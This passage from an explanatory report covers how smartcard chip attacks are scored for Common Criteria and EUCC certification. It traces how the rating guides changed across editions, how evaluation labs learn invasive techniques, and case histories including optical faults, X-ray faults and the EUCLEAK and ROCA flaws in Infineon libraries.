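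This exception relies heavily on the developer's claims. As a safeguard, the developer has to analyse the threat from "sibling products", which are products on the market that share features with the chip but have fewer defences or more functions. An attacker could buy one and practise on it, so a suitable sibling lowers the points for the open sample. If the sibling is freely available but nobody outside knows that it would work as a substitute, the sample still earns 2 points.

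The two scores should be close, and a large gap needs further analysis. The laboratory never carries out the attack without the open sample, so its score for that case is always partly an estimate. If the laboratory underestimates how much the sample helped, it may fail a chip that no outsider could realistically break.

### A fault attack scored in 2006 and again today

Schröder also rated a simple fault attack on a hypothetical device without specific sensors. The current guide contains a similar example, in which an attacker uses a laser to cause a fault in a hypothetical unprotected chip and bypass an authentication check.

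| Factor | 2006, identification | 2006, exploitation | 2025, identification | 2025, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
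| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Not needed: 0 | – | Not needed: 0 | – |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The attack scored 23 in 2006, and the newer example scores 18. The whole difference comes from identification, where the attacker in the newer example is proficient and has public information, instead of being an expert who knows the card's commands. The levels used to rate the 2006 attack are still worth the same points, so with the same judgements about time, skill and tools, it would still score 23 in the current table.

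That fits what one would expect after years of published work on fault attacks, as methods that once required an expert become routine. But two invented examples are weak evidence of a trend, since the devices may differ in ways the short descriptions omit.

The tools are also hard to classify. Schröder's examples, a microscope and a photo flash, were rated together as specialised equipment. The current list puts flash lights and binocular microscopes in the standard class, but optical microscopes in the specialised class. With standard equipment, the 2006 attack would lose another four points and score 19. The result therefore depends on which microscope the attacker needs, a detail that public examples rarely give.

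### What the chip's package adds

The guide's appendix covers packages, meaning the material and connections around a chip. On most ordinary smartcards, the package is easy to remove and adds nothing to the rating. In other products, the chip sits under a second component or is surrounded by resin or a protective mesh, and an attacker may ruin many samples trying to reach it.

A vendor can include the package in the evaluated product. The laboratory then adds points under access to samples, according to three levels of effort. Low effort adds nothing, medium effort adds 1 point for identification and 2 for exploitation, and high effort adds 2 and 4.

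The appendix applies this to the laser attack that scores 18 on a bare chip. If the chip sits under a second package that it doesn't depend on, the score rises to 21. If the chip is glued to another chip and needs a fast connection to it to work, the score is 24. Both scores are well below 31, so a strong package can't make up for a chip that is easy to attack once exposed, and can only help one that already scores at least 25.

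Six points seems low because ENISA defines high effort as involving multiple experts and rare bespoke tools. If the laboratory entered those demands in the ordinary rows for both phases, the laser attack would score 31 and the chip would pass. The guide prevents this by making the package points cover all the effort of removal. The result is also hard to reconcile with another of the guide's rules, that bespoke equipment should lead to at least moderate attack potential, or 25 points.

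The limit was probably set low out of caution. ENISA regards methods for removing packages as less mature than side-channel or fault attacks, and a package that looks hard to remove today may become easy to remove once somebody publishes a method. European countries haven't yet agreed on which removal methods count as standard, so laboratories have to discuss individual cases with their certification body.

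### How the editions changed

The guide goes back to at least 2002. In 2006 Merle presented version 2.0 of its scoring table beside version 1.0. The new version added levels for multiple experts, multiple bespoke tools and very critical hardware design. It also introduced open samples as a factor, with the rule that the lower score counts, and kept the same bands.

Further changes appear in version 2.9 of May 2013, a mandatory Common Criteria document that BSI edited, and then in version 3.1, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020).

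| | 2006 | 2013 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time with points | Over a month | Over a month | Over four months | Over four months |
| Levels for number of samples | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Focused ion beam | – | Bespoke | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke | Low-end specialised, high-end bespoke |
| Open samples, sensitive and critical | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 9 | 5 and 9 |
| Maximum extra points for package | None | None | 6 | 6 |
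| Attack classes | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Threshold for high attack potential | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The 2006 figure for attack classes comes from Schröder's list of the catalogue, and the others come from the public guide.

In 2013 every focused ion beam and scanning electron microscope counted as bespoke, but by 2020 the low-end models of both counted as specialised, which implies a price below €200,000. This is the most telling change for invasive attacks, and it takes two points off the score for each phase. If a low-end machine were enough for the hypothetical ion-beam attack that scored 34, the attack would score only 30 and the chip would fail at AVA_VAN.5.

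Computing power also became cheaper. The 2013 edition gave a network of PCs as an example of bespoke equipment. The 2020 edition classifies hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment and a high-end graphics card as standard.

Other changes raised scores, which made it easier for chips to pass. The new time level can add three points over the two phases, and a critical open sample is worth three more points than before. If the vendor in Schröder's power analysis had protected its open samples at the critical level, the attack would have scored 29 under the old points and 32 today, provided the estimate without open samples was at least as high. These changes suit vendors, but they have a reasonable technical basis. An attacker who needs half a year faces a harder task than one who needs five weeks.

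Some rules on open samples became stricter at the same time. In 2013 the laboratory could disregard its open-sample score whenever the attack was not practical without the sample. The conditions about public availability and the developer's formal assertion, and the rule on sibling products, came later.

The attack classes changed mostly through regrouping, so fewer classes don't mean that laboratories have fewer attacks to consider. The 2006 list had separate entries for power analysis, a more advanced form of it, and electromagnetic attacks. By 2013 one chapter on side channels covered all three, and a new chapter covered the separation of applications. The 2020 edition had a chapter on malformed Java Card applications, but the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) doesn't list one in its contents.

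New material was added within the classes. The part of the 2020 edition on open samples has a procedure for rating attacks that use machine learning, and by 2025 the side-channel chapter covered such attacks too. That chapter also mentioned Spectre and Meltdown, processor attacks that became public in 2018 but were absent from the 2020 chapter. Simple card chips mostly lack the processor features that these two attacks exploit, so their inclusion may mean that the guide is now written with larger chips in mind.

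These comparisons don't reliably show when JHAS learned something. In May 2013 the guide still dated its collection of attacks to the last quarter of 2005. The title pages of the 2020 and 2024 editions contain leftover text from a May 2016 draft, so the revision was under way at least four years before the 2020 edition. The group could have discussed low-end ion beams during those years or earlier.

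The editions also give no reasons for changes in the values. JHAS may have seen a new attack, a tool may have become cheaper, or vendors and laboratories may have settled a dispute. Advances in invasive attacks would mostly appear in the restricted catalogue, while the public outline of physical attacks has hardly changed since 2013. The public guide does show that the members' view of an attacker's resources changed, and roughly by how much.

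ENISA based its 2025 text on the 2024 edition. The only changes it lists from ENISA's previous version are clearer rules on access to "critical+" information and a reference to a new document on composite evaluations. Critical+ is the highest level of product knowledge, which the 2020 edition called "very critical". The working rules also no longer mention JHAS, though the introduction still credits it. The 2020 edition referred doubts about the state of the art to JHAS, but ENISA now refers them to "the relevant ECCG level".

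### When a new attack arrives

A new attack can lower a chip's standing immediately. If a laboratory knows of no successful attack below 31 points and then finds one at 28, the chip no longer qualifies for AVA_VAN.5. However, the first use of a new method often scores higher because the time and expertise spent developing it count towards identification.

These development points eventually expire. The certification body chooses a date after which the method counts as mature, and laboratories can then no longer count the effort of inventing it, only the work of adapting it to a particular chip. In 2013 each certification body chose the date, although the bodies were expected to coordinate. By 2020 JHAS harmonised the date, and under the 2025 text the harmonisation takes place within the EUCC.

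Suppose identifying a new side-channel attack requires more than a month, an expert, sensitive information and specialised equipment, which scores 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 points. Repeating it requires more than a month, a proficient attacker and the same equipment, which adds 8 + 2 + 4 = 14. The total is 31, so the chip just passes. After the method matures, identification takes less than a month and only proficient skill. That lowers the identification score to 12 and the total to 26, so an identical chip would fail.

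The choice of date therefore matters a lot to vendors, and it is difficult. Laboratories are supposed to rate an attack as if an outsider performed it. A method that every JHAS member knows may still be unknown to criminals, who would have to spend months developing it. But if the group waits until the method is public, new chips will enter service without adequate protection against it, so an early date is safer for card issuers.

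A lower score does not automatically affect certificates already issued. The score is part of an evaluation, and BSI warns that a certificate describes the product on the day of issue. The chip from the example would keep its certificate after the attack matured, while a new chip with the same weakness would be refused one. The older certificate would be reconsidered only if someone examined the chip again, for instance in a reassessment or because the certificate holder reported a vulnerability.

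A composite evaluation can also reveal the problem, because a laboratory that tests a new passport or bank card on an older certified chip may find that the chip no longer withstands current attacks. ENISA requires the results of tests with open samples to reach at least the certification body for the new product, which must then take appropriate steps with the body responsible for the chip. The new product may fail even though the chip's own certificate is still valid. A card issuer comparing two AVA_VAN.5 certificates should therefore check when the laboratories finished their tests, because an attack scored for the older certificate might get a different score today.

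## How new invasive techniques reach evaluation laboratories

A new attack affects certificates only if laboratories can carry it out. A laboratory may hear of an invasive technique from other members of JHAS, read about it in a journal, hire somebody who already uses it, get it with a new machine, or discover it in its own experiments. Each route depends on the laboratory's existing capabilities, for which certification schemes set a minimum.

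### What a licensed laboratory must be able to do

ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) sets the current minimum for evaluation laboratories, officially abbreviated as ITSEFs. Evaluators who test chips need detailed knowledge of circuits, memory cells and chip layout, and must understand how a manufacturer turns a design into silicon. They must also know the standard attacks on smartcards, adapt them to the product and, in principle, devise new ones. ENISA refers evaluators to the public rating guide, not the restricted catalogue, for a fuller account of the attacks.

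For invasive attacks, evaluators also need experience in failure analysis, which uses the same tools to find out why a chip is defective. ENISA expects evaluators to operate standard and specialised tools themselves. A trained operator may run the most expensive machines, but the evaluator has to know enough to direct the work, because an attack may call for something the operator wouldn't expect.

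A laboratory must also have unlimited access to the tools and own most of them. Under Common Criteria's earlier *Requirements to perform Integrated Circuit Evaluations* (2013), unrestricted access was enough. A laboratory could hire a bespoke machine if an evaluator was present to instruct the operator and the laboratory protected the vendor's samples and its own know-how at the outside facility. It could also subcontract work, but only to a competent laboratory, such as one that complied with the international standard for that work.

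These demands fall mainly on laboratories that test chips. For a composite evaluation, where the product is software on a certified chip, ENISA doesn't expect the laboratory to have bespoke failure-analysis equipment, because the chip's evaluation has already covered the attacks that require it. Fewer laboratories therefore need to learn a new invasive technique, but the others would be unlikely to notice if those laboratories missed it.

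To get a licence, a laboratory must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and convince the certification body that it is competent in this field. The older Common Criteria text calls evaluation reports the "ultimate measure" of a laboratory's performance, but a new laboratory has none to show. Test products can provide evidence of competence instead, as Japan's test smartcard did. France also sets its laboratories a challenge every year.

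According to the same text, the necessary knowledge "cannot be gathered through short-term training but requires years of relevant experience". If that is right, a laboratory without the machines and practised staff could learn what to test for from a written description of an invasive attack, but couldn't run the test. A leaked catalogue would likewise mainly help attackers who already had access to a well-equipped laboratory and someone who could use it.

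The sources of the claim aren't entirely disinterested. Five certification bodies developed the text with contributions from JHAS and ISCI, and existing laboratories benefit if newcomers find the field hard to enter. But Japan's experience supports the claim, since the country relied on training in Europe as well as its liaison with JHAS.

The rating guide gives more weight to written instructions, on the assumption that a second attacker can work from a script. The script may save that attacker months of developing the method, but the attacker still needs much of the manual skill. An attack with an advanced ion beam, for example, still scores 4 points for expertise in exploitation, compared with 5 in identification.

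### Ten French laboratories and one device

In 2019 ANSSI gave the same device to all ten laboratories licensed for CSPN, a French national scheme separate from Common Criteria. ANSSI and the laboratories described the results in *Inter-CESTI* (CESTI is the French abbreviation for an evaluation laboratory).

The device was WooKey, an open-source encrypted storage device that ANSSI had developed. It has a microcontroller, a touch screen and a removable smartcard that the user needs to unlock the data. Each laboratory received an open unit with reprogrammable cards and a locked unit like a user's. ANSSI was considering a new type of CSPN licence for products that mix hardware and software, so it gave software laboratories mostly hardware tests and hardware laboratories more software tests than usual.

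This design makes it hard to tell how far the laboratories agreed, because they mostly had different tasks and the published overview of 15 attack paths contains no comparable scores. The main overlap was on the bootloader, the program that starts the device and cannot be updated. Several teams tried to make it, or the microcontroller it runs on, skip a security check.

| Target | Method | Reported result |
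|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller's protection against reading its memory | Voltage glitch | Worked in 1.5% of attempts at the best setting |
| The same protection | Electromagnetic pulse | No success in 150,000 attempts; the chip died during a second campaign |
| Bootloader's check that this protection is on | Voltage glitch | Worked in about 10% of attempts |
| Protection and check together | Two voltage glitches | Worked in 0.1% of attempts |
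| Bootloader's check of the device's software | Electromagnetic pulse | First success after 500 attempts, 7% after tuning |

Voltage glitches weakened the read protection, but electromagnetic pulses did not. The team that used pulses took its timing from a published article about a voltage attack on a related chip. The comparison isn't quite fair, because electromagnetic pulses have many more settings to search. Still, if two laboratories had each chosen one of these methods in a real evaluation, only the laboratory using voltage glitches would have had an attack to rate.

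Another test concerned the radio signals that a screen and its cable give off. The laboratory had no special expertise in this, but with free software and a receiver that cost about €2,500, it reproduced a known attack on a video cable in a couple of days. That published method had spread quickly because someone had put it into software. The laboratory then picked up signals from WooKey while someone entered a PIN, but didn't recover the PIN. No public tool existed for decoding that kind of signal, and the laboratory had only four days for the whole test.

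ANSSI and the laboratories publicly disclosed far more than a normal evaluation would allow, including code, equipment, success rates and the resulting repairs to WooKey. They could because the design was already public and no vendor had anything to lose. They left out some less interesting work, such as tests of the USB software. They concluded that all ten laboratories could work effectively outside their specialities. The laboratories helped to write the article, so they probably wouldn't have named a weak one, although the article does report several failed attempts.

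ANSSI excluded the smartcard chip in WooKey's removable card from the exercise because it already had a Common Criteria certificate. ANSSI also excluded lasers, ion beams and chemical removal of chip packaging, because these attacks were beyond the level that CSPN covers. The results therefore can't show whether these laboratories were good at invasive attacks. The method of checking a laboratory against a common target is still relevant to such attacks, as is the finding that cheap commercial kits had made fault injection easy to take up. A similar exercise with invasive attacks would cost much more and destroy many samples. To measure agreement on ratings, ANSSI would also have to give several laboratories the same task.

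### Optical faults, 2002

In May 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson, of the University of Cambridge, announced that they could change single bits in a chip's memory with light. Their paper, *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, describes doing this with a $30 second-hand camera flash, a microscope and an ordinary microcontroller. They called the attack "semi-invasive" because the attacker opens the package but doesn't touch the circuit. Until then, the best-known way of causing such errors was to disturb the chip's power or clock signal.

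Engineers had used lasers since the 1960s to simulate the effects of radiation on electronics, but Skorobogatov and Anderson found no published work on using lasers to control what a chip did.

The researchers discussed the attack with card manufacturers before announcing it publicly, and delayed the announcement until they had a defence to offer. According to *Vulnerability Is Discovered in Security for Smart Cards* (Markoff, 2002), several manufacturers acknowledged the weakness. One replied that its testers had already considered similar attacks and that it believed its products were safe.

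Gemplus, then the largest smartcard maker, went further ten days later. In a statement carried by SecureIDNews' *Attacks on smart cards are a current issue in the media* (2002), it said it had known of such attacks "for a number of years", though it conceded that some older cards might be vulnerable. The statement is the most direct claim that insiders knew of the attacks first, but it is weak evidence because Gemplus was trying to reassure customers and gave no date or document. Gemplus also described the light attack as one type of fault attack, a class that researchers had openly discussed since at least 1997. It may therefore have known about fault attacks for years without knowing that a camera flash could cause faults.

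Gemplus made one good technical point. The Cambridge paper showed how to cause a fault, but recovering a secret from a smartcard takes further work that differs between chip designs. Skorobogatov and Anderson had tested only a microcontroller, although they understood that the method would work against at least one card on the market. An evaluation laboratory with many cards and their design documents was much better placed to find out which ones were at risk.

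JHAS had taken up the technique by 2006. Schröder's slides from that year, on the Common Criteria portal, include an example of a fault attack that uses the Cambridge tools, so the example probably came from the published paper. It isn't evidence of what the group knew in 2001, because a speaker would naturally choose a public attack for a public talk.

Most likely, a few companies had experimented with light, or at least thought about it, but most had not understood how cheap and precise it could be. If JHAS's predecessors had widely shared the attack before 2002, fewer manufacturers would probably have had to learn about it from Cambridge.

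### Tarnovsky's attack on an Infineon chip, 2010

On 2 February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the small American security company Flylogic, demonstrated an invasive attack at the Black Hat conference near Washington. Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010) reported that he had used an electron microscope and read unencrypted code from the chip's data bus, the wires that connect its parts. Security Magazine's *Identity Card Chip Vulnerable Claims Black Hat Speaker* (2010) identified the chip as Infineon's SLE 66 CL PE. Computers used chips of this family to protect encryption keys, and Tarnovsky said that the newest electronic passports used them too.

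CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reported that the work took six months. Much of the difficulty was in reaching the right wires without destroying the chip and avoiding the traps its designers had built in. Tarnovsky said the technique would work on every Infineon chip with the same basic design.

Infineon replied that it had known during its own testing that this type of attack was possible. Independent tests had found that the attack required so much skill that few users were at risk. Joerg Borchert, an Infineon vice president, called the risk "manageable" because an attacker would break into only one computer at a time.

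Infineon's claim is easy to believe about the type of attack. Eight years earlier, Skorobogatov and Anderson had described listening to a smartcard's bus with fine needles as the standard passive invasive attack, and said probing had been a big problem for the industry in the mid-1990s. Tarnovsky's achievement was to get past the defences of this particular chip, and Infineon didn't say that its engineers or the independent testers had done the same. They may have, or they may have judged the attack difficult without completing it. The "independent tests" were probably part of a certification, since Security Magazine repeated a report that the British government had certified Infineon's chips. None of this shows what JHAS had discussed.

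The reply is consistent with how certification works, because a chip can be breakable and still pass, so Infineon and Tarnovsky could both have been right. If a laboratory rated an attack like Tarnovsky's today, identification would score 6 points for six months of work, 5 for expert skill and 5 for a bespoke electron microscope. If an expert with the same machine could repeat the attack in two or three weeks, exploitation would add 6 points for time, 4 for skill and 6 for equipment. With public information and fewer than ten samples, the total would be 32, just above the 31 points needed for AVA_VAN.5. If a low-end microscope were enough, the total would be 28 and the chip would fail. Only the six months and the electron microscope come from press reports, and the other values are guesses.

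One specialist in a small company, Tarnovsky, managed an attack that the industry considered very difficult, so such skill isn't confined to licensed laboratories. It does seem to be tied to individuals. A laboratory would probably gain more from hiring someone like Tarnovsky than from a detailed written account of the attack, because that person could also deal with the next chip's defences.

### Focused X-rays, 2017

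In September 2017 a French team from inside the certification system presented an X-ray attack that could alter a single transistor. In *Nanofocused X-Ray Beam To Reprogram Secure Circuits*, Anceau, Bleuet and colleagues used a beam 60 nanometres wide at the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. They changed one bit of a program on a microcontroller, which then accepted wrong PINs.

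Some of the X-ray faults lasted until the team heated the chip, whereas most laser faults disappear when the laser is switched off. An attacker could therefore disable a sensor first and attack the rest of the chip later. X-rays also pass through the package and the metal shields meant to stop ion beams. The team first targeted an old 350-nanometre chip, but reported similar results on a 45-nanometre one.

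The slides for *X-Ray a New Way to Attack / Modify Integrated Circuits* (Anceau, Bleuet and colleagues, 2018) list four of its six authors as staff of CEA-Leti's licensed evaluation laboratory, a fifth as working elsewhere at the institute, and the sixth as working at the synchrotron. CEA's *Leti ITSEF presentation on circuit security takes Best Paper Award at CHES17* (2017) calls them a team from the laboratory. Alain Merle, who had presented JHAS's rating method in 2006, was also from this laboratory.

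Insiders knew first because they made the discovery. The team thanked two colleagues for help with experiments in May 2016, so it could have told JHAS up to 16 months before the public, but it is not known whether it did.

The idea had been public for much longer. In conference slides from August 2002, Skorobogatov and Anderson (2002) listed X-rays as a way to erase memory underneath a chip's metal protection. The French team cited two later mentions, from 2004 and 2013, neither with practical success. One of its members, Jessy Clédière, had co-written the 2013 paper. Most of the physics came from research on how radiation damages electronics in space. Researchers had lacked the equipment, since X-ray beams narrow enough to hit one transistor had existed for only a few years.

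Formal adoption was slower than publication. France's research agency ANR later gave €614,802 to a four-year follow-up project. Its coordinator, Anceau, wrote in *Xrays Non invasive modification of integrated circuits* that such attacks "may one day" become part of Common Criteria certification. TIMA, a Grenoble research laboratory that took part, explained that they were not ready because the experiments had covered only memories and fairly old chips, ordinary attackers presumably couldn't use a synchrotron, and nobody understood the physics well enough to say which defences would work.

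The second of these limits has since weakened. Later experiments caused faults with an ordinary laboratory X-ray source, although its spot was wide enough to hit about 15 memory cells at once. Anceau and colleagues had used academic synchrotron time, which scientific committees allocate, but noted that companies could get access much more easily and quickly. An evaluator rating the attack would have to decide how much weight to give a machine that can only be rented.

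The knowledge spread first among the laboratory's neighbours. Minatec's *X-ray attacks of new generation integrated circuits* (2023) advertised a doctoral project on the subject at the laboratory, which it said "always seeks new attack means". *X-Ray Fault Injection on Power OFF devices*, by Grandamme, Bossuet and Dutertre, then studied X-ray faults in chips that were switched off. Two of the three worked at a centre near Marseille that CEA-Leti shares with an engineering school. Doctoral students are well placed to pass on this kind of skill because they spend years with the equipment and may then take jobs at another laboratory or a chip maker.

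### Whether insiders are ahead of the public

When vendors claim they already knew about an attack, it may be because JHAS members are ahead of the public, or because members and outside researchers draw on the same people, journals and machines.

If members were far ahead of public research, most chips would probably have defences by the time an attack became public, or at least a dated document would later show that members already knew of it. In the case of the optical attack, one unnamed company believed its products were safe, and several others acknowledged a problem. Infineon's claim in 2010 concerned a type of attack that was already in the open literature. The X-ray team was ahead by little more than a year, until it published its own work.

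There is more evidence that industry and academic researchers share their sources. Tony Boswell, the evaluator who spoke about JHAS in 2012, described its work as bringing attacks "from research topics into common use". CARDIS printed the other speakers' biographies beside his abstract, and they show how closely industry and universities overlap. Stefan Mangard studied side-channel attacks at Graz University of Technology until 2007, then joined Infineon, and from 2010 also taught in Munich. Marc Joye spent seven years at Gemplus and has written more than 100 papers. Researchers with such backgrounds can follow academic work without a closed group and can also teach academics a good deal.

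Laboratory staff also use the open literature. In their X-ray paper, Anceau and colleagues credit Skorobogatov and Anderson with revealing that light could be used for attacks, and failure-analysis engineers with explaining how it works. Two members of the team had presented research on laser faults at a failure-analysis conference in 2013.

Equipment may matter as much as people in bringing new techniques to laboratories. Lasers, electron microscopes and synchrotron beams all came from other fields, and each made new attacks possible once someone used it on a security chip. The 2013 Common Criteria text allows for this by including unnamed "new" failure-analysis tools in its list of bespoke equipment. When such a tool becomes available, several groups may discover the same attack independently. There is no direct evidence that equipment makers tell laboratories about attacks, but they may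 spread a technique just by selling the same machine to everyone. Makers of cheap fault-injection kits come closer to passing on attacks directly, because their products are designed for attacks and ready to use.

Shared sources are a better explanation for the spread of general techniques than a secret lead among insiders. Insiders probably do know more about whether a technique works against a particular chip, because they have design documents and open samples, test many products, and keep their reports confidential. But they can still miss flaws, such as EUCLEAK in certified Infineon chips, which an outside researcher published in 2024.

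A larger lead is still possible, because all three histories concern attacks that became public. The restricted catalogue may contain techniques that JHAS members discovered and kept to themselves. Vendors have good reasons to keep such attacks quiet while vulnerable cards are in use, but laboratories have a reason to publish, since they compete for customers and staff. The X-ray paper won the best-paper award at the main conference in the field, and CEA presented it as proof of its laboratory's "leading role".

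## EUCLEAK: a weakness that certified evaluations missed

EUCLEAK is a side-channel attack on security chips from Infineon. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small research company in Montpellier, published it in September 2024. The attacker measures a chip's electromagnetic emissions while the chip signs a message, then calculates the secret key from those measurements. The attack isn't invasive, so it isn't evidence of how invasive techniques spread.

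It is still a test of the closed system, because JHAS is supposed to keep laboratories up to date on side channels too. The weakness was in Infineon's cryptographic library, the software that runs cryptographic operations on the chip. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) estimates that it had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.5, or AVA_VAN.4 for chips used in computers. The laboratories had the source code, while Roche worked with products he could buy and a modest set of equipment.

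### The flaw and what an attacker needs

Infineon's library produces signatures with ECDSA, a common standard based on elliptic curves. Products that use the library include the YubiKey, a small Yubico device that people plug into a computer to log in to websites. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number, which must stay secret because anyone who learns it can calculate the private key. The duration of one step in the computation varied slightly with this number. The library disguised the number with a random mask before that step, but the mask was too short to protect it.

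Roche carried out the full attack on a YubiKey 5Ci and a Feitian smartcard. He also found strong signs of the flaw in two newer Infineon products, including a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that protects keys in many computers. He concluded that every Infineon security chip running Infineon's library was probably vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. Some passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars use such chips, but he tested none of these. Large card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own libraries, so many products with Infineon chips were probably safe.

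The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. For the YubiKey, Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost another €30,000, though he was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. The measurements took a few minutes and the calculation about 24 hours, which he thought better software could cut to less than an hour.

The attacker also needs the device, and often the victim's password. Roche could open a YubiKey's plastic case in seconds or minutes without breaking the device, but an attacker would have to repair the case to return the device unnoticed. A YubiKey has a separate key for each website account, so the attacker must repeat the measurements for each account. Roche therefore advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since logging in without one would be riskier.

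### Two years of work and four months of warning

Nobody can choose or read the keys inside a YubiKey, which makes it a poor device to learn on. Roche looked for a product he could control that had a similar chip, and found the Feitian card, which was cheap and let him load his own keys and software. In the rating guide's terms, the card was a sibling product, and it gave him much of what a laboratory gets from an open sample.

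| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Roche notices the timing differences and works out how the mask operates |
| 2023 | The first version of the attack fails, and Roche closes the project |
| Early 2024 | He reopens it and reconstructs the rest of the algorithm |
| 21 March 2024 | The attack works on the Feitian card |
| 5 April 2024 | The attack works on the YubiKey |
| 19 April 2024 | NinjaLab informs Infineon, Yubico, Feitian, BSI and ANSSI |
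| 6 May 2024 | Yubico releases firmware with its own library |
| 26 July 2024 | Infineon tells NinjaLab that it has a working patch |
| 3 September 2024 | NinjaLab publishes the attack |

The companies and agencies had about four and a half months to prepare. Infineon fixed the flaw by making the mask much longer, and offered Roche a TPM with the new library so he could test it. He declined because he couldn't properly check the fix without the source code, and left that to the evaluation laboratory.

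### How the vendors and agencies replied

Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche contacted the company, so its quick update was partly luck. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) came out the day EUCLEAK was published and rated the severity as moderate, 4.9 out of 10. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) gave the same score for the company's login devices.

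Customers can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so older keys remain vulnerable. *Yubikey cloning attack*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, reports that Yubico said it would consider replacements case by case. Early customer reports suggested that the company was turning individuals down.

Infineon had still made no public statement by March 2025, according to Roche's conference slides, also titled *EUCLEAK* (2025).

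BSI published a post on 9 September 2024 and told heise online in mid-September that German identity cards, passports and residence permits were not vulnerable, because none of them combined an Infineon chip with Infineon's library. This answer covered only documents used in Germany. In BSI's own certificate database, Roche had found several passport software developers that used the library directly, including Eviden, the maker of CardOS.

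BSI later said it was still analysing other products, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Manufacturers would inform their own customers about updates where necessary, and BSI had shared information through a SOG-IS disclosure process. Warnings therefore mostly went down the supply chain, so a government that bought passports from a card maker would depend on that company to pass the warning on.

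ANSSI had certified the YubiKey 5 under CSPN, the lighter French scheme. In its report on that product, ANSSI (2021) cautioned that a certificate doesn't guarantee that a product has no exploitable vulnerabilities. The agency acknowledged NinjaLab's message on the day it arrived and met the company in June 2024, but it seems to have made no public comment on EUCLEAK.

### What happened to the certificates

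BSI reserves the right to revoke a certificate when an exploitable vulnerability becomes known. ANSSI has a similar policy and leaves certificates out of its main Common Criteria list if a known vulnerability has invalidated them. In the traceable cases, however, BSI issued new certificates, and it didn't treat all products alike.

BSI issued three new TPM certificates in 2024 that covered the corrected software. A certificate it issued in October 2024 for one family of smartcard chips dropped an affected version of the library and added a new one, according to the change note in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*. BSI (2026) has since certified that family again, this time under the EUCC.

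Other certificates still covered the affected library versions. On 4 September 2024, one day after NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, BSI (2024) certified another chip family with one corrected version of the library and three affected ones. The laboratory had presumably tested the correction while the attack was still confidential, so the closed process worked quickly. BSI (2025) renewed that certificate on 10 July 2025 with the same four versions. Six days later, BSI (2025) certified a more recent chip with both an old and a new version. Roche's slides from March 2025 show nine chips with new AVA_VAN.5 certificates that still included a vulnerable library, eight from BSI and one from the Dutch scheme.

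The manuals are the most likely explanation for why a library with a published flaw was certified. Infineon reissued them for the three affected versions on 16 August 2024, three weeks after it reported a working patch. BSI reported in July 2025 that no attack with high attack potential succeeded, provided that users apply all the measures the developer requires. The new manuals may include instructions for software developers to add their own protection or avoid certain functions. Infineon distributes them only as personalised files, so outsiders can't check this.

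If so, the certificate is formally correct but easy to misread. BSI's report still lists ECDSA signatures among the functions of all four versions. In the notes for users, BSI tells them to follow the manuals but doesn't single out the three older libraries. A company that builds on the chip would get the manuals, but a bank comparing public reports would have no reason to ask which library its card supplier had chosen.

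EUCLEAK has led to no visible change in the rating documents. The evaluation that BSI certified in July 2025 used the February 2024 edition of the public guide and a May 2022 version of the restricted catalogue, both older than NinjaLab's warning. The changes ENISA lists for its 2025 guide concern other matters. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the guide already required laboratories to consider side-channel attacks. A lesson about one algorithm would belong in the restricted catalogue, and a newer edition may well contain it. BSI or the laboratories may also have changed how they test signature software without announcing it.

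### ROCA, an earlier flaw in the same vendor's software

Infineon had faced a similar problem in 2017, when researchers published ROCA, an attack on RSA keys. RSA is an older method of encryption and signature that relies on large prime numbers. Infineon's library used a shortcut to find these primes faster, which made the keys much easier to break.

ROCA let an attacker calculate a private key from the public one without touching the device. This made it more dangerous to users than EUCLEAK, since an attacker could work on many keys remotely. According to Flaherty, in *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, the attack could break common key lengths with a reasonable amount of computing power and affected chips made as early as 2012. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates.

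Infineon commented publicly that time. Its *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* attributes the attack to "advanced mathematical methods" that the researchers had recently developed, and describes such shortcuts as common practice. It also calls key generation on the card "seldom used, but important".

In both cases the flaw was in the library, and researchers outside the certification system found it. But the evaluations may have missed ROCA for a different reason. BSI says in its recent reports that it did not rate the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, citing a provision of German law. If the older certificates had the same limit, the laboratory may not have been required to look for a mathematical weakness in the keys. Even months of measuring the chip's emissions might also have failed to reveal the problem with the primes.

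### Why the evaluations missed EUCLEAK

The eighty evaluations were not independent chances to find the flaw. Roche counted 77 certificates for 19 chip models in four families, so many were renewals. Laboratories may reuse earlier results when they evaluate a new version, as they did for both BSI certificates of July 2025. Roche's count excludes composite evaluations, but these normally rely on the chip's own evaluation. Later evaluations could therefore have relied for years on one early judgement that the library was safe.

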